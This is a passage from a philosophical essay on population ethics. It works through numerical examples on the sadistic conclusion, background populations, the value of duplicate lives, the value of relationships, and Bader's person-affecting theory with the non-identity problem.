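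Asheim and Zuber's formula gives the same ranking in this case, with scores of 25.7 and 25.0 when β is 0.8. The egalitarian formula ranks the hundred people at 5 higher, but it implies the sadistic conclusion in other cases. If we again start with ten people at 10, adding one person at −1 scores 91.5, while adding ten people at 1 scores only 76.25 because ten newcomers have many more complaints in total than one.

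Both additions make things worse on this view, as a defender can point out, because the average starts at 10 and falls in either case. So the view doesn't imply that we should create anyone who will suffer. But this doesn't explain why adding a hundred good lives should be a greater loss than adding one miserable life. An egalitarian can at least appeal to the new inequality. Kowalczyk shows that rank-weighters can't always give this explanation. If we start with people at 1 and 10, Asheim and Zuber's formula gives 6.05 for adding six people at 1 and 6.2 for adding one person at −1, even though the outcome with the six extra people is more equal by the usual measures.

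Pivato examines a way to avoid the sadistic conclusion, which is to treat people who never exist as if they were at level zero. Creating someone at 5 then counts as raising a person from 0 to 5, and creating someone at −10 as lowering a person from 0 to −10. If it is always better to raise someone's level, the first is an improvement and the second is not, so the sadistic conclusion can't arise. Sider's theory works this way. However, a theory of this kind that only weights levels by rank must favour inequality among people with positive levels to avoid the repugnant conclusion, which is why Sider's theory ranks Q above P.

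Separable theories can also imply the sadistic conclusion. A theory that subtracts 6 from each person's welfare and adds up the results gives −16 for the person at −10 and −100 for the hundred people at 5, so it ranks adding the one person as better. The sadistic conclusion is therefore a problem for many theories on which adding a good life can make things worse, whether or not they compare people with one another.

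### When most of the population is unaffected

The examples so far leave out the people and animals who will have lived at the same welfare levels whatever we do. In real choices, this background population is huge. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when it is large enough, many non-separable theories give the same verdicts as separable ones.

The average view is the easiest case. Suppose the background contains N lives with an average of c, and an option adds n lives at levels w₁ to wₙ. Extending the earlier formula, the average changes by

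[(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)]/(N + n).

If N is much larger than the number of lives that any option adds, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking of the options depends on the numerator. The numerator subtracts c from each person's level and adds up the results. This is critical-level utilitarianism, which is a separable theory.

A few extra lives may be enough to change the ranking. Suppose that, besides the ten people at 10, there are seven others at level 0. Adding the person at −10 now gives an average of 90/18, or 5, while adding the hundred people at 5 gives 600/117, or about 5.13, so the seven extra people reverse the ranking.

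Egalitarian theories converge on prioritarian ones. Suppose half of a vast background population is at 0 and the other half is at 10. When k is 0.75, raising someone by one unit contributes 1.75 if they are below 0, because it reduces their complaint against everybody in the background. It contributes 1 if they are between 0 and 10, because their complaint against the upper half shrinks by as much as the lower half's complaints against them grow. Above 10, it contributes only 0.25. Since the background levels are fixed, these amounts depend only on the person's own level, as prioritarians think they should.

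Under Asheim and Zuber's formula, by contrast, the weight on anyone better off than the background population approaches zero as that population grows. If β is 0.8 and the background contains 37 people at welfare level 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. One unit for the worse-off newcomer therefore outweighs 901 units for the other. Tarsney and Thomas treat this as a serious objection to the formula, which seems right.

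The real background is large. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, but other animals far outnumber them. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. Including all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰, most of them fish. Even if mammals are weighted by their lifespan and the number of neurons in their cortex, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, the total is equivalent to about 10¹³ humans, about a thousand times the number alive now.

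Tarsney and Thomas use such figures to work out what the average view implies about preventing human extinction. Suppose 10 billion people are alive at level 1, and 10¹⁷ future people at level 2 have an even chance of existing. If there is no background population, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk that the future people never exist would justify lowering the present generation's average level by at most two billionths of a unit. With 10¹³ background lives averaging 0, the limit is four millionths. With 10²⁰ it is 0.02, or 2 per cent of the present generation's well-being, almost exactly what critical-level utilitarianism implies. The calculation assumes that we should rank gambles by their expected average, and there is less argument for this than for ranking them by their expected total.

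None of this answers the Egyptian objection, because to apply the average view we still have to know c, which now depends mainly on how well fish and small mammals have lived. Tarsney and Thomas think c is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, since most wild animals die young. If the universe contains many advanced civilisations, c could have almost any value.

The average view is also much less appealing as a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. If c is 0, adding enough lives that are barely worth living is better than adding any given number of wonderful ones. If c is positive, adding enough people with good lives below c is worse than adding any given number of people with terrible lives. A separable theory of the kind Tarsney and Thomas consider has one of these problems, but the average view has the first with some backgrounds and the second with others.

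### Whether a duplicate adds as much as the original

If the universe is large enough, it may contain exact copies of particular lives. Similarity between lives is also a relation, but well-being levels don't reflect it. P contains two people at level 5 whether they have nothing in common or are identical in every thought and feeling. A copy might add less value than the original, either because two identical brains produce only one experience between them or because they produce two and the second is worth less.

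Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues against the first possibility, which he calls Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere, so on this view nothing we did could cause additional pain.

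Bostrom also argues that if every possible observation occurs somewhere, a measurement is evidence about the world only because accurate readings occur more often than mistaken ones. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once, so accurate readings would be no more common than mistaken ones. Both arguments depend on a very large universe, but the point about torture requires only one copy and is persuasive by itself.

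Someone might reply that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and therefore cannot matter, a view described in *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*. Bostrom offers a way of counting copies. In his example, sheets of insulation split every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthways. The two halves can't work separately before the split, but afterwards each could respond to different inputs in its own way, so there are two computers and two streams of experience.

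Bostrom thinks there can be a fractional number of experiences if the insulation is imperfect or the parts are unreliable. This is strange, but a fractional quantity can still matter.

A copy might add less value than the original, even if it has its own experience. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) imagines that we can run a conscious emulation of a human life on an isolated computer. We could run Alice's life N times, identically, or run the lives of N different people. Scanning one brain would be cheaper than scanning N, so if each repetition counts in full, we should normally choose to repeat Alice's life.

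Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), written by William MacAskill and based on work with Tarsney, rejects this conclusion. It compares a world of varied and excellent lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is a copy of the best-off person in the first. MacAskill finds the varied world better. Almost every familiar theory implies the opposite, because raising everyone in the varied world to the level of the best off would be an improvement, and the result would have the same well-being levels as the world of copies. A theory can rank the varied world higher only if its ranking depends on more than well-being levels.

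On the saturation view, similar experiences have diminishing value. In a simplified version, a type of experience with total well-being x contributes x/(x + 1) to the value of a world. If the two people in P have experiences of different types, P is worth 5/6 + 5/6, or 1.67. If they are exact copies, P is worth 10/11, or 0.91, so the second person adds only 0.08 to the first person's 0.83. In the full theory, experiences that are merely similar also reduce each other's value. Ancient Egyptians therefore affect the value of a life today only to the extent that their experiences resembled those in it. The theory gives every world a number, so its ranking is complete too.

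The main challenge, suggested in *The reified referent*, is that variety may be useful, for example for exploration, without being valuable in itself. Forethought replies that most people, given an extremely long life, would not choose to relive one perfect moment for ever, even if they could never get bored. But that shows at most that variety is good for the person who experiences it. No copy of Alice lives through the other copies' lives, so none of them misses out on variety because the others exist.

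Suffering is a harder problem for the saturation view, which by default treats bad experiences in the same way as good ones. The millionth identical torture then adds almost nothing to the badness of the world, although it hurts its victim as much as the first. MacAskill admits that some of the theory's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept. Pivato describes the opposing intuition, that a trillionth life of terrible suffering adds as much evil as the first, and suggests using different functions for good and bad lives. The saturation view could do the same and let suffering add up without limit. It would then lose one of its advantages, because a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh any good outcome, even a certain one.

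## The view that relationships between experiencers are themselves good

Most of the comparative theories above compare outcomes using only each person's well-being level. But two outcomes with the same levels can differ in how many people are friends, spouses or members of a community. On what we can call the relationship view, such relationships make an outcome better by more than the amount they benefit the people in them.

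### Organic unities

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic. His example is the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought was very good. He thought that the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Consciousness alone can't account for the rest of the value, since people are conscious of many things without anything very good resulting.

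A part of a whole is different from a means to it. Under different laws of nature, we might get the same good without the means we now need, but a friendship between two people could never exist without those two people. Moore also held that a part keeps exactly the value it has alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two things have values a and b by themselves, and together they form a whole with an additional value c, the total is a + b + c. Someone who rejects Moore's strict definition of intrinsic value could say instead that the combination raises the value of one of the parts by c, which gives the same total.

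The additional value can be negative. Suppose that a victim's pain has a value of −5 and a sadist's pleasure at the sight of it has a value of 2. Simple addition gives −3, which implies that the sadist's enjoyment improves matters. Moore can add −4 for the whole, which brings the total to −7. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) describes two ways to avoid this extra term. Kant held that happiness is good only in someone with a good will, so the sadist's pleasure does not have a value of 2. Michael Zimmerman suggests that merely being pleased is too unspecific to have value, and that only being pleased about a particular thing has value. If that works in every case, we can go back to simple addition.

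Moore ranked personal affection, together with the enjoyment of beauty, above all other goods. In *The Ideal* he analyses affection as an organic whole made up of a fitting emotion, an awareness of someone's admirable qualities, and a true belief that the person has them. None of these is worth much alone. He thought true belief so important that a fair appreciation of a real person can be as good as the love of a far more admirable being who doesn't exist.

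The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Moore's lovers only admire each other and never need to do anything together. They should also "trade up" whenever someone slightly more admirable comes along, because only the other person's qualities matter. Adding mutual help and concern for each other's happiness would solve the first problem. A theory could solve the second by counting a lasting relationship as valuable in itself, so that leaving an old friend for a slightly better one destroys something valuable.

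### Metz's relational theory

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, gives a fuller account of what the relationship involves. *A Relational Moral Theory* (Metz 2022) draws on African philosophers who treat communal relationship as central to morality. On his account, what matters is how individuals relate to one another. He contrasts this with individualism, which he finds in both utilitarian and Kantian ethics, and with the view that the group comes first.

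In a communal relationship, as in many close families, people identify with each other and show solidarity (Woodard, *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*). People identify with each other when they think of themselves as a "we", enjoy a sense of belonging, and coordinate what they do for each other's sake or for the sake of the relationship. They show solidarity when they try to understand each other's goals, sympathise with each other, and act out of compassion or altruism to improve each other's lives.

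Metz gives the highest value to the *capacity* for communal relationship, so it doesn't follow that he thinks an outcome is better the more of this relating it contains. He uses the capacity to answer two other questions. The first is about moral status, that is, which beings we owe moral treatment for their own sake. Beings that can both identify with others and be identified with have full status, while beings that can only be identified with, as Metz thinks is true of most animals, have partial status. The second is which actions are right, and his answer is those that honour the capacity.

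Honouring something is different from producing as much of it as possible. If the aim were to maximise friendship, you should betray one friend if that would cause five pairs of strangers to become friends. Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, holds that one normally may not treat innocent people in a very unfriendly way, even to bring about more friendliness. Respect for the capacity for friendliness can also permit unfriendly acts, as when a peacekeeper shoots attackers to save the woman they are trying to kill.

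Metz's theory therefore doesn't tell us how to rank outcomes by the relationships they contain. He gives the capacity priority because he thinks an acceptable moral theory must limit what we may do to people for the sake of good results. But someone can accept such limits and still think more friendship makes an outcome better.

Woodard doubts that the capacity to relate could matter so much unless the relationships did. We usually value a capacity because of what people achieve by using it well. People can also use this capacity to sustain a toxic relationship that makes everyone involved miserable. It is hard to explain why we have no reason to support that use unless we mention how bad the relationship is. The simplest answer to both points is that good relationships are valuable and bad ones are not. This answer would use Metz's description of community in a way he rejects.

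### Real friends and simulated friends

In *The Ideal*, Moore imagined someone who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, none of which is real. He judged a universe containing only this person to be much worse than one in which the scenery and companions existed, both because the companions would themselves be valuable and because the solitary person's beliefs were false. The example is hard to judge, however, because making the companions real also adds people to the universe.

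Outcomes F and S have the same number of people. In F, Mira and Tom are lifelong friends. In S, they never meet, and each spends the same years with a simulation that looks and talks just as the other does in F but has no experiences and no good of its own. Neither ever finds out, and every moment feels to each of them exactly as it does in F.

In S, Mira still thinks of herself as part of a "we" and feels sympathy and a sense of belonging. But there is nobody whose goals she understands or whose life she improves, and nobody does these things for her. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, friends care about each other's welfare for the other's sake. Mira's simulated friend doesn't care about her and has no welfare she could care about.

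Suppose F contains two lives at level 5. On the narrow form of the intrinsic view, only what goes on inside an experiencer counts, so S also contains two lives at level 5 and the outcomes are equally good. If having real friends is part of living well, Mira and Tom are both worse off in S, perhaps at level 4. Someone who holds the relationship view can accept that they are worse off and add that the friendship is also good in itself, with a value of, say, 1.

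The last two theories both rank F above S. To distinguish them, we need a third outcome, C, which is the same as S except that each person gets enough extra pleasure to raise their level by 1.

| Theory | F: real friends | S: simulated friends | C: simulated friends, extra pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only inner states count | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Friendship is part of well-being | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Friendship is part of well-being and also adds 1 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

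If friendship matters only as a part of well-being, the extra pleasure in C makes up for the lack of friendship, and F and C are equally good. On the relationship view, F is still better, although neither person is better off in it. If we raise the extra pleasure from 1 to 1.2, C's total is 10.4. Both people are now better off in C, but the relationship view still ranks F higher. The view therefore has a serious drawback, since it conflicts with the Pareto axiom in Harsanyi's theorem.

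Moore described something close to S. He imagined that a real person worthy of affection has qualities exactly like the ones someone loves, but that the qualities loved are not that person's. He thought this less satisfactory than loving the person who really exists. Many people will agree, but his judgement doesn't help us choose between the last two rows of the table, because when he wrote *Principia Ethica* he had no separate notion of what benefits Mira. He thought that "good for Mira" could mean only "good, and located in Mira".

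Suppose that Tom is real, but someone has used drugs or genetic engineering to make him love Mira. Metz says that he would not want a spouse who was with him because of such an intervention, since he wants to be freely chosen. If that reaction is right, the value of a relationship depends on how it came about as well as on how the two people now treat each other.

### Whether relationships matter only for what they do for people

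Perhaps communal relationships are good only because they make people's lives go better. Woodard shows that this simpler theory can explain a lot. Metz thinks we have a reason to greet people, especially elders, beyond the benefits of everyone doing so, because greeting is partly a matter of respect. Woodard replies that a practice of mutual respect could be justified by its effects on well-being even though well-being is not each person's reason for taking part. We greet someone to show respect, and we keep up the practice because it makes life better. If we found that it generally made life worse, we might well reform it or give it up.

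That last point shows only that the value of relationships can be outweighed. Someone who thinks that relationships have value of their own can also agree to give up a practice that does enough damage to well-being. A better test is to ask whether anything would be lost if a practice disappeared and everyone's well-being stayed the same.

The comparison between F and S is such a test for anyone who thinks that well-being consists of experiences. A hedonist has to say that nothing is lost in S, and can try to explain why it seems otherwise. Heathwood describes a similar explanation, that people prefer a varied life to a repetitive one because repetition usually causes boredom. Likewise, false friends usually let us down in the end, so we may be unable to stop expecting trouble in S even when told there will be none. Moore saw this problem and made the illusion in his example complete and permanent.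 This rules out the bad effects, but readers may still expect them.

Still, a preference for F doesn't seem to be just a fear of being found out. People who want friends usually want someone to be there, not just to keep believing that someone is. This counts against hedonism, but it gives little support to the relationship view, because friendship could be part of well-being. To support the relationship view, we would have to judge that F is better than C, and intuitions about that comparison are probably much weaker.

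Another objection is that the relationship view values the wrong thing. In *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, Molefe argues that if we justify favouring our friends solely by appealing to friendship, we fail to value them for their own sake. Someone who visits a friend in hospital to preserve a valuable friendship seems to have missed the point of visiting. But people don't have to be motivated by a ranking of outcomes. If friendship consists partly in caring about a friend for the friend's own sake, then visiting for the sake of the friendship produces less of what the relationship view values.

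### "Relational value" in environmental ethics

Writers on conservation have had a parallel argument about people's relationships with nature. They usually distinguish instrumental value, which a forest has if it is useful, from intrinsic value, which it has regardless of people. Many of them think these two categories leave out what the forest means to someone who grew up beside it. Deplazes-Zemp (2024), in *Beyond Intrinsic and Instrumental*, defends a third category, relational value. Himes and Muraca, in *Relational values*, distinguish it from the broader idea that all valuing involves a relation between someone who values and something valued.

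Baard (2024), in *‘Relational Values’ is Neither a Necessary nor Justified Ethical Concept*, argues that relational value is an unnecessary new category. If all values are relational, the word "relational" adds nothing to "value". If relational value is meant to fill a gap between intrinsic and instrumental value, the gap comes from pairing the wrong terms, because the opposite of intrinsic is extrinsic and the opposite of instrumental is final. A rare stamp, like Diana's dress, can have value that is both extrinsic and final, and philosophers already have a name for this combination.

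Other defenders of relational value appeal to nature's part in a flourishing life. Baard replies that flourishing alone then explains why these relationships matter. He also thinks it sets a more sensible threshold for which relationships matter. Access to grazing land is essential to the culture of Sámi reindeer herders, whereas a person's fond memories of a nearby wood may not matter in the same way, even though both are relationships with a place.

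Most of this doesn't affect the relationship view. Baard argues against a new category of value, and the relationship view doesn't need one. As with Lincoln's pen, a Moorean can assign the value to the whole made up of the two friends and their friendship, and a follower of Korsgaard can assign it to the friendship itself. The cases also differ because environmental writers are mostly concerned with a relation between a valuer and a thing valued, such as a person and a forest, and the forest doesn't care about the person who loves it. Friendship is a relation between two experiencers, and a third person can judge it to be good.

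Two of Baard's points do apply to the relationship view. Its defenders need to say which relationships count and why, as Woodard's example of a toxic relationship also shows. They also need to explain what value relationships have beyond everything they contribute to people's lives, the question raised again by comparing F and C.

### Weighing relationships against well-being

The relationship view can give a complete ranking. The simplest version adds a fixed amount for each friendship:

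V = total well-being + c × number of friendships.

Suppose two friends each have a welfare of 5 in one outcome, and two strangers each have a welfare of 6 in another. If the friendship itself has value c, the first outcome scores 10 + c and the second scores 12, so the friends' outcome is better if c is more than 2 and worse if c is less than 2. Moore's organic unities don't prevent us from ranking outcomes this way, since a + b + c, where a and b are the two people's welfare, is still a sum.

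For large groups, the formula can rate an outcome as very good even when everyone in it has a bad life. Among ten people there are 45 possible friendships. If all ten lives are at −1, which is worse than neutral even after including the benefits of friendship, and c is 1, the outcome scores −10 + 45 = 35. Limiting each person to four friends gives 20 friendships and a score of 10, which is still positive. A defender could count friendships only between people whose lives are worth living. A defender could also make c small, but then friendship would seldom outweigh much else.

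The view does not specify what c should be. Sidgwick thought this was a reason to accept only one ultimate good, since he saw no way to justify a definite scheme for weighing several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moore's reply that seeking unity and system "at the expense of truth" is not the business of philosophy. Sidgwick's own theory also has this problem, since hedonists disagree about how to weigh pain against pleasure.

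Environmental planners have to do this sort of weighing in practice. The Nature Futures Framework, which the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES has adopted for designing scenarios, represents instrumental, intrinsic and relational value as the corners of a triangle and the space between them as a continuum of perspectives. *Conceptualizing irreconcilable disagreements in the nature futures framework* (2026) questions whether the perspectives form a continuum, looking mainly at the edge between intrinsic and instrumental value.

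If they don't, there may be no correct rate of exchange between some values, and the ranking may have gaps. For example, if every value of c from 1 to 3 is equally acceptable, the friends at 5 and the strangers at 6 may go unranked, just as P and R did when the weight β was unsettled. But c could also be exactly 1.7 even if no one could tell. Metz admits that he has "no algorithm" for balancing the interests of individual animals against the stability of the ecosystems that they and others depend on. He attributes some of the difficulty to imperfect information, which can make a choice hard even when one option is better.

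## The view that goodness is always goodness for someone

On the relationship view, F can be better than C even though neither Mira nor Tom is better off in F. Many philosophers reject this because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Some of them go further and hold that things can be good only by being good for some experiencer.

### What "good for" adds to "good"

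Korsgaard argued for this claim in *The Relational Nature of the Good* (2013) and develops it in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), which come from a book in progress. On her account, a thing is good because it is good for someone, so goodness is a relation between a thing and an experiencer.

The view that goodness is always goodness for someone doesn't imply that we should promote whatever is good for someone. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for a person who hopes to earn a living as an assassin, but nobody has to help that person acquire them. Korsgaard reserves "just plain good" for ends that we have decided, on reflection, are worth pursuing.

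Other defenders explain the relation differently. Kraut takes "good for" to mean something like "suited to", and identifies the good of a living thing with the full development of its capacities. Connie Rosati traces the value of what is good for you to the value you have as a person. Fix, in *Grounds of Goodness*, compares goodness with food. Some things are food for cows and others for cats, but nothing is simply food, and Fix thinks nothing is simply good either.

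Their main opponent is Moore, who held that "good for Mira" could mean only that a thing is good and Mira has it, or that it is good that Mira has it. Korsgaard objects to the first meaning by pointing out that a carrot is good for a rabbit but not for a cat. If being good for an animal were a matter of having something good, a carrot would be good for both. She challenges the second meaning by asking why it is good that Mira has friends. The natural answer is that having friends is good for Mira, which explains plain goodness by "good for" and not the other way round.

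The carrot is a weak example, because Moore could say that carrots are only a means to the rabbit's health or pleasure. Friendship is a better example, but a Moorean could reply that what is good in itself is friendship between beings whose nature it suits, which leaves out tortoises.

Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, turns this kind of reply into a general argument and reaches a conclusion that Donald Regan had also reached. Hurka accepts that "good for" has many ordinary meanings. Some are purely descriptive, as when we say that regular oil changes are good for a car or that a tax cut was good for the rich. Others combine plain goodness with a description, as when "good for you" means "good, and a state of you". But Hurka denies that there is a further concept that is evaluative and doesn't reduce to plain goodness.

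Suppose one hedonist holds that only pleasure is good for individuals, that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that we should promote what is simply good. Another holds that only pleasure is simply good and that we should promote it. Both tell us to promote pleasure, so it is hard to see what the first hedonist's extra step adds. If it restricts what can make a thing good, for instance to things that suit someone's nature or fit their attitudes, the second hedonist can adopt the same restriction without the words "good for". Or perhaps the value itself is a value-for-Mira, over and above the facts about Mira that give rise to it. Hurka finds this idea mysterious and complains that its defenders have hardly tried to explain it.

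This argument is strong against anyone who thinks that "good for" merely supplements "good". It doesn't settle how to rank outcomes, because the person-affecting restriction can be restated in terms of plain goodness. Hurka suggests that we could read it as the claim that nothing counts morally as a good unless it gives someone a simply better life than they would have had without it. Someone who talks only of plain goodness can accept or reject that claim, and the choice affects whether R is better than P. Whether to accept the restriction therefore matters more than which concept comes first.

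### People as containers

Bader starts by noting that the formula for total utilitarianism adds up a number for each life without specifying what kind of value the number measures. The number could measure how good the life is for the person living it, or how good it is, impersonally, that the life takes place. Critics often complain that total utilitarianism treats people as mere containers of happiness. Bader thinks this complaint is fair only against the impersonal version.

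On the purest impersonal view, there is no such thing as personal good. Its defenders want happiness to exist, but not because it is good for anyone. They would value happiness just as much if it could exist without anyone having it.

A more moderate version recognises both kinds of good and connects them with a conversion function. If a life has level w for the person living it, it adds f(w) to the goodness of the world:

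V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ).

For a utilitarian, f is a straight line through zero. For a prioritarian, it is a curve that flattens out, such as the square root, and for a critical-level utilitarian, it subtracts a fixed amount. Bader objects that on these views personal good is relevant but not significant, because it matters only as an input to f. He compares this to someone who can recognise a beautiful painting but appreciates it only because beautiful paintings are worth more money.

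Creating a person can make the world impersonally better without making anyone better off, as adding the third person to P does. Parfit remarked that the greatest mass of milk might be found in a heap of bottles each containing a single drop, and the repugnant conclusion has the same structure. Subtracting a fixed amount per person can avoid that conclusion, but Bader thinks this still treats people as containers, each of which now loses a little value, so that we have a reason to use fewer of them. The average view has the same problem. If everyone alive is at −5, adding a person at −1 raises the average but benefits nobody.

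Hurka replies to part of this complaint by arguing that simple goodness doesn't require us to care about a total and ignore what makes it up. Suppose we can give either a small pleasure to one person or a slightly larger one to another. The two pleasures are separate good things in separate lives, and if we produce the larger, the smaller never exists. We can regret that even if all pleasure is the same simple good.

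This works well when the people exist either way, but it is less reassuring about creating people, because by the same reasoning we could regret the pleasure that someone who never existed would have felt. That is very close to deploring a situation in which some happiness lacks a person, the attitude Bader set out to criticise.

A theory could hold that both personal and impersonal good matter morally. Suppose we can either raise an existing person's wellbeing from 5 to 10 or create a new person with wellbeing 5. Each option adds 5 units of impersonal good, but the first also adds 5 units of personal good. Bader calls this over-counting and objects that it biases the theory against people who don't yet exist. Some people would welcome that bias, but they would still face his other objection, that the two goods have no common unit. Two outcomes would therefore go unranked whenever one had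 more personal good and the other had more impersonal good. Bader also argues that outcomes with different numbers of people cannot be compared in personal good. If he is right, the theory leaves those outcomes unranked as well.

### Building a ranking from personal good

Bader concludes that we should do without impersonal good. Every fact about which outcome is better must then reduce to facts about what is good for people. It is unclear how much of a ranking of outcomes these facts can support. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit distinguishes pairs of outcomes with exactly the same people, pairs with the same number of people but not all the same ones, and pairs with different numbers of people. Bader needs a separate argument for each kind of pair.

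P and Q contain the same people. Moving from P to Q gives one person 3 units and takes 3 from the other. To compare the outcomes, we have to weigh the gain against the loss, and neither person's point of view includes both. Dennis McKerlie inferred that anyone who weighs them must take an impersonal point of view. Korsgaard concludes, more radically, that if a thing is good only through its relation to someone, then adding goods across people removes the relation that made them good, and the sum need not be good for anyone in particular. She grants that this may seem wildly counterintuitive, since it seems better to save five people than one, and looks for other reasons to help more people when we can.

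Bader replies that we can evaluate outcomes from a plural point of view. Two people can carry a piano together although neither carries it alone, and this is a fact about the two of them, not about some third thing. In the same way, P and Q can be equally good for the two people together. Bader adds that we already weigh a bad year against a good one when we assess a whole life, although no single year contains both. The analogy is imperfect, because one person lives through both years and nobody lives both of the lives in Q. But it shows that weighing goods found in different places needn't introduce a new kind of goodness.

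To compare outcomes with equally many people, Bader relies on impartiality, which he distinguishes from impersonality. An impersonal judgment disregards how an outcome affects anyone, whereas an impartial one only has to be the same whoever occupies each position. Weak impartiality means that it doesn't matter which of the existing people gets which level, so Q is as good as its mirror image. Bader adopts a strong form, on which it doesn't matter who exists either. A world containing only Ann, at level 5, is then as good as one containing only Beth, at level 5.

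Impartiality alone doesn't require adding up the levels. The egalitarian formula also gives Q and its mirror image the same score, but it ranks both below P. Bader excludes such formulas on the grounds that a penalty for inequality, or extra weight for the badly off, brings in a value that is not anyone's personal good. This argument will persuade only people who already agree that all goodness is personal.

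Bader does not rank pairs of outcomes with different numbers of people. He takes "better for" to be a relation between two lives. A life at 8 is better than a life at 5, and a life at 5 is better than a neutral life at 0. But someone who never exists has no life, not even a neutral one, so there is no second life to compare and there are no facts about how it goes that could make it better or worse. Existing is therefore not better, worse or equally good for a person compared with never existing.

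The resulting theory is same-number utilitarianism. For any outcomes X and Y,

X is at least as good as Y if and only if X and Y have the same number of people and X's total is at least as great as Y's.

P and Q each have two people and a total of 10, so they are equally good. R has three people, so it is neither better nor worse than P or Q, nor equally good. The ranking is complete among outcomes with the same population size, but no two outcomes of different sizes are comparable. Someone guided by it can always avoid an option if another is better, but often cannot find one that is at least as good as all the others.

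These gaps are very wide. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, describes an outcome in which a vast number of people suffer horribly. In the alternative, they all have excellent lives, and so does one extra person. Arrhenius uses the case against a different theory, but Bader's ranking also leaves these outcomes unranked, because their populations differ by one. It is hard to believe that adding one happy person prevents the rescue of all the others from being an improvement. This seems a more serious problem for Bader than anything about P and R, on which many people have no firm view.

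The formula has the same gap if the extra person is miserable. Adding someone at −10 to P surely makes things worse, but the formula doesn't imply this. In *The asymmetry*, Bader uses a further constraint of structural consistency to explain why adding miserable lives is bad. The person-affecting view explains only why adding happy people is not an improvement.

### The non-identity problem

Many choices affect which people will exist. In an example from Caspar Hare, Mary is recovering from an illness and could conceive a child now or wait until she is well. A child conceived now would be less healthy than one conceived later, but the two would be different children. Climate policy has similar effects on a larger scale, because it changes who meets whom and when they have children.

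Nebel's *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction* (2019) gives a minimal version of the non-identity problem. Either Ann will exist or Beth will, and Beth's life would go better, say at welfare level 8 rather than 5. It seems better that Beth exist. But her existence isn't better for Ann, who would not exist, and it isn't better for Beth if existing cannot be better for someone than not existing. The person-affecting restriction then implies that it is not better at all. In Arrhenius's more extreme case, our choice determines whether future people have blissful or hellish lives, and different people would exist in each case. The restriction then implies that the blissful future is no better than the hellish one.

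A narrower view avoids part of this problem. It holds that a miserable life is worse for someone than non-existence but a good life is not better, so the hellish future is worse. But Arrhenius compares a future in which people have lives barely worth living with one in which different people have excellent lives. Neither future is worse than non-existence for the people in it, so the narrower view still doesn't imply that the first is worse.

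Narrow views also have trouble with transitivity. Suppose that an outcome is better whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Here is a version of a case from Arrhenius, with numbers added.

| Outcome | Lea | Max | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | does not exist |
| 2 | does not exist | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | does not exist | 8 |

Only Max exists in both 1 and 2, and 2 is better for Max. Only Noor exists in both 2 and 3, and 3 is better for Noor. Only Lea exists in both 3 and 1, and 1 is better for Lea. So 2 is better than 1, 3 is better than 2, and 1 is better than 3. If "better than" is transitive, this is a contradiction.

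Bader's theory avoids both problems. The outcome with Ann and the outcome with Beth each contain one person, and Beth's total of 8 is greater than Ann's total of 5, so the outcome with Beth is better. All three outcomes in the table have two people and a total of 13, so they are equally good. Strong impartiality makes these rankings possible because it lets us compare Beth's life with Ann's without asking whether anyone exists in both outcomes.

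Harney (2023) argues in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare* that this solution gives up what it was meant to protect. Beth's existence is better for Beth than Ann's existence would be for Ann, but this comparison between two people doesn't make the outcome better for either of them. Bader describes the reduction of all value to personal good as a much stronger requirement than the person-affecting restriction. Yet his ranking breaks the restriction as most people understand it, since it counts the outcome with Beth as better although it is better for nobody.

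Harney also thinks that harm to a particular person should count for something. If outcome 3 comes about instead of outcome 1, Lea drops from 8 to 5 and nobody gains, since Noor would not otherwise have existed. Harney argues that 3 is surely worse in at least one respect, but Bader's comparison of totals shows no difference between the two outcomes. This is a good objection, but the cycle shows that such harms cannot always decide the ranking. Each of the three outcomes is worse for someone and better for nobody than one of the others, so a ranking that always followed such harms would be circular.

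So Bader's verdict about Ann and Beth is plausible, but it is no longer clear why that verdict counts as person-affecting. Anyone who accepts the verdict needs another basis for the objection that adding the third person to P is better for nobody.

### A conflict without any change in population

Nebel argues that the restriction also fails when the same people exist whatever happens. He assumes that some lives are incomparable in how well they go. A great philosopher's life may be neither better nor worse than a great artist's, nor equally good. If the two were equally good, giving the philosopher asthma would make that life worse than the artist's, which doesn't seem right.

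Cat and Dana are identical twins. In each of these outcomes, one is a great philosopher and the other a great artist.

| Outcome | Cat | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Original | philosopher with asthma | artist with asthma |
| Swapped | artist with asthma | philosopher with asthma |
| Swapped and healthy | artist | philosopher |

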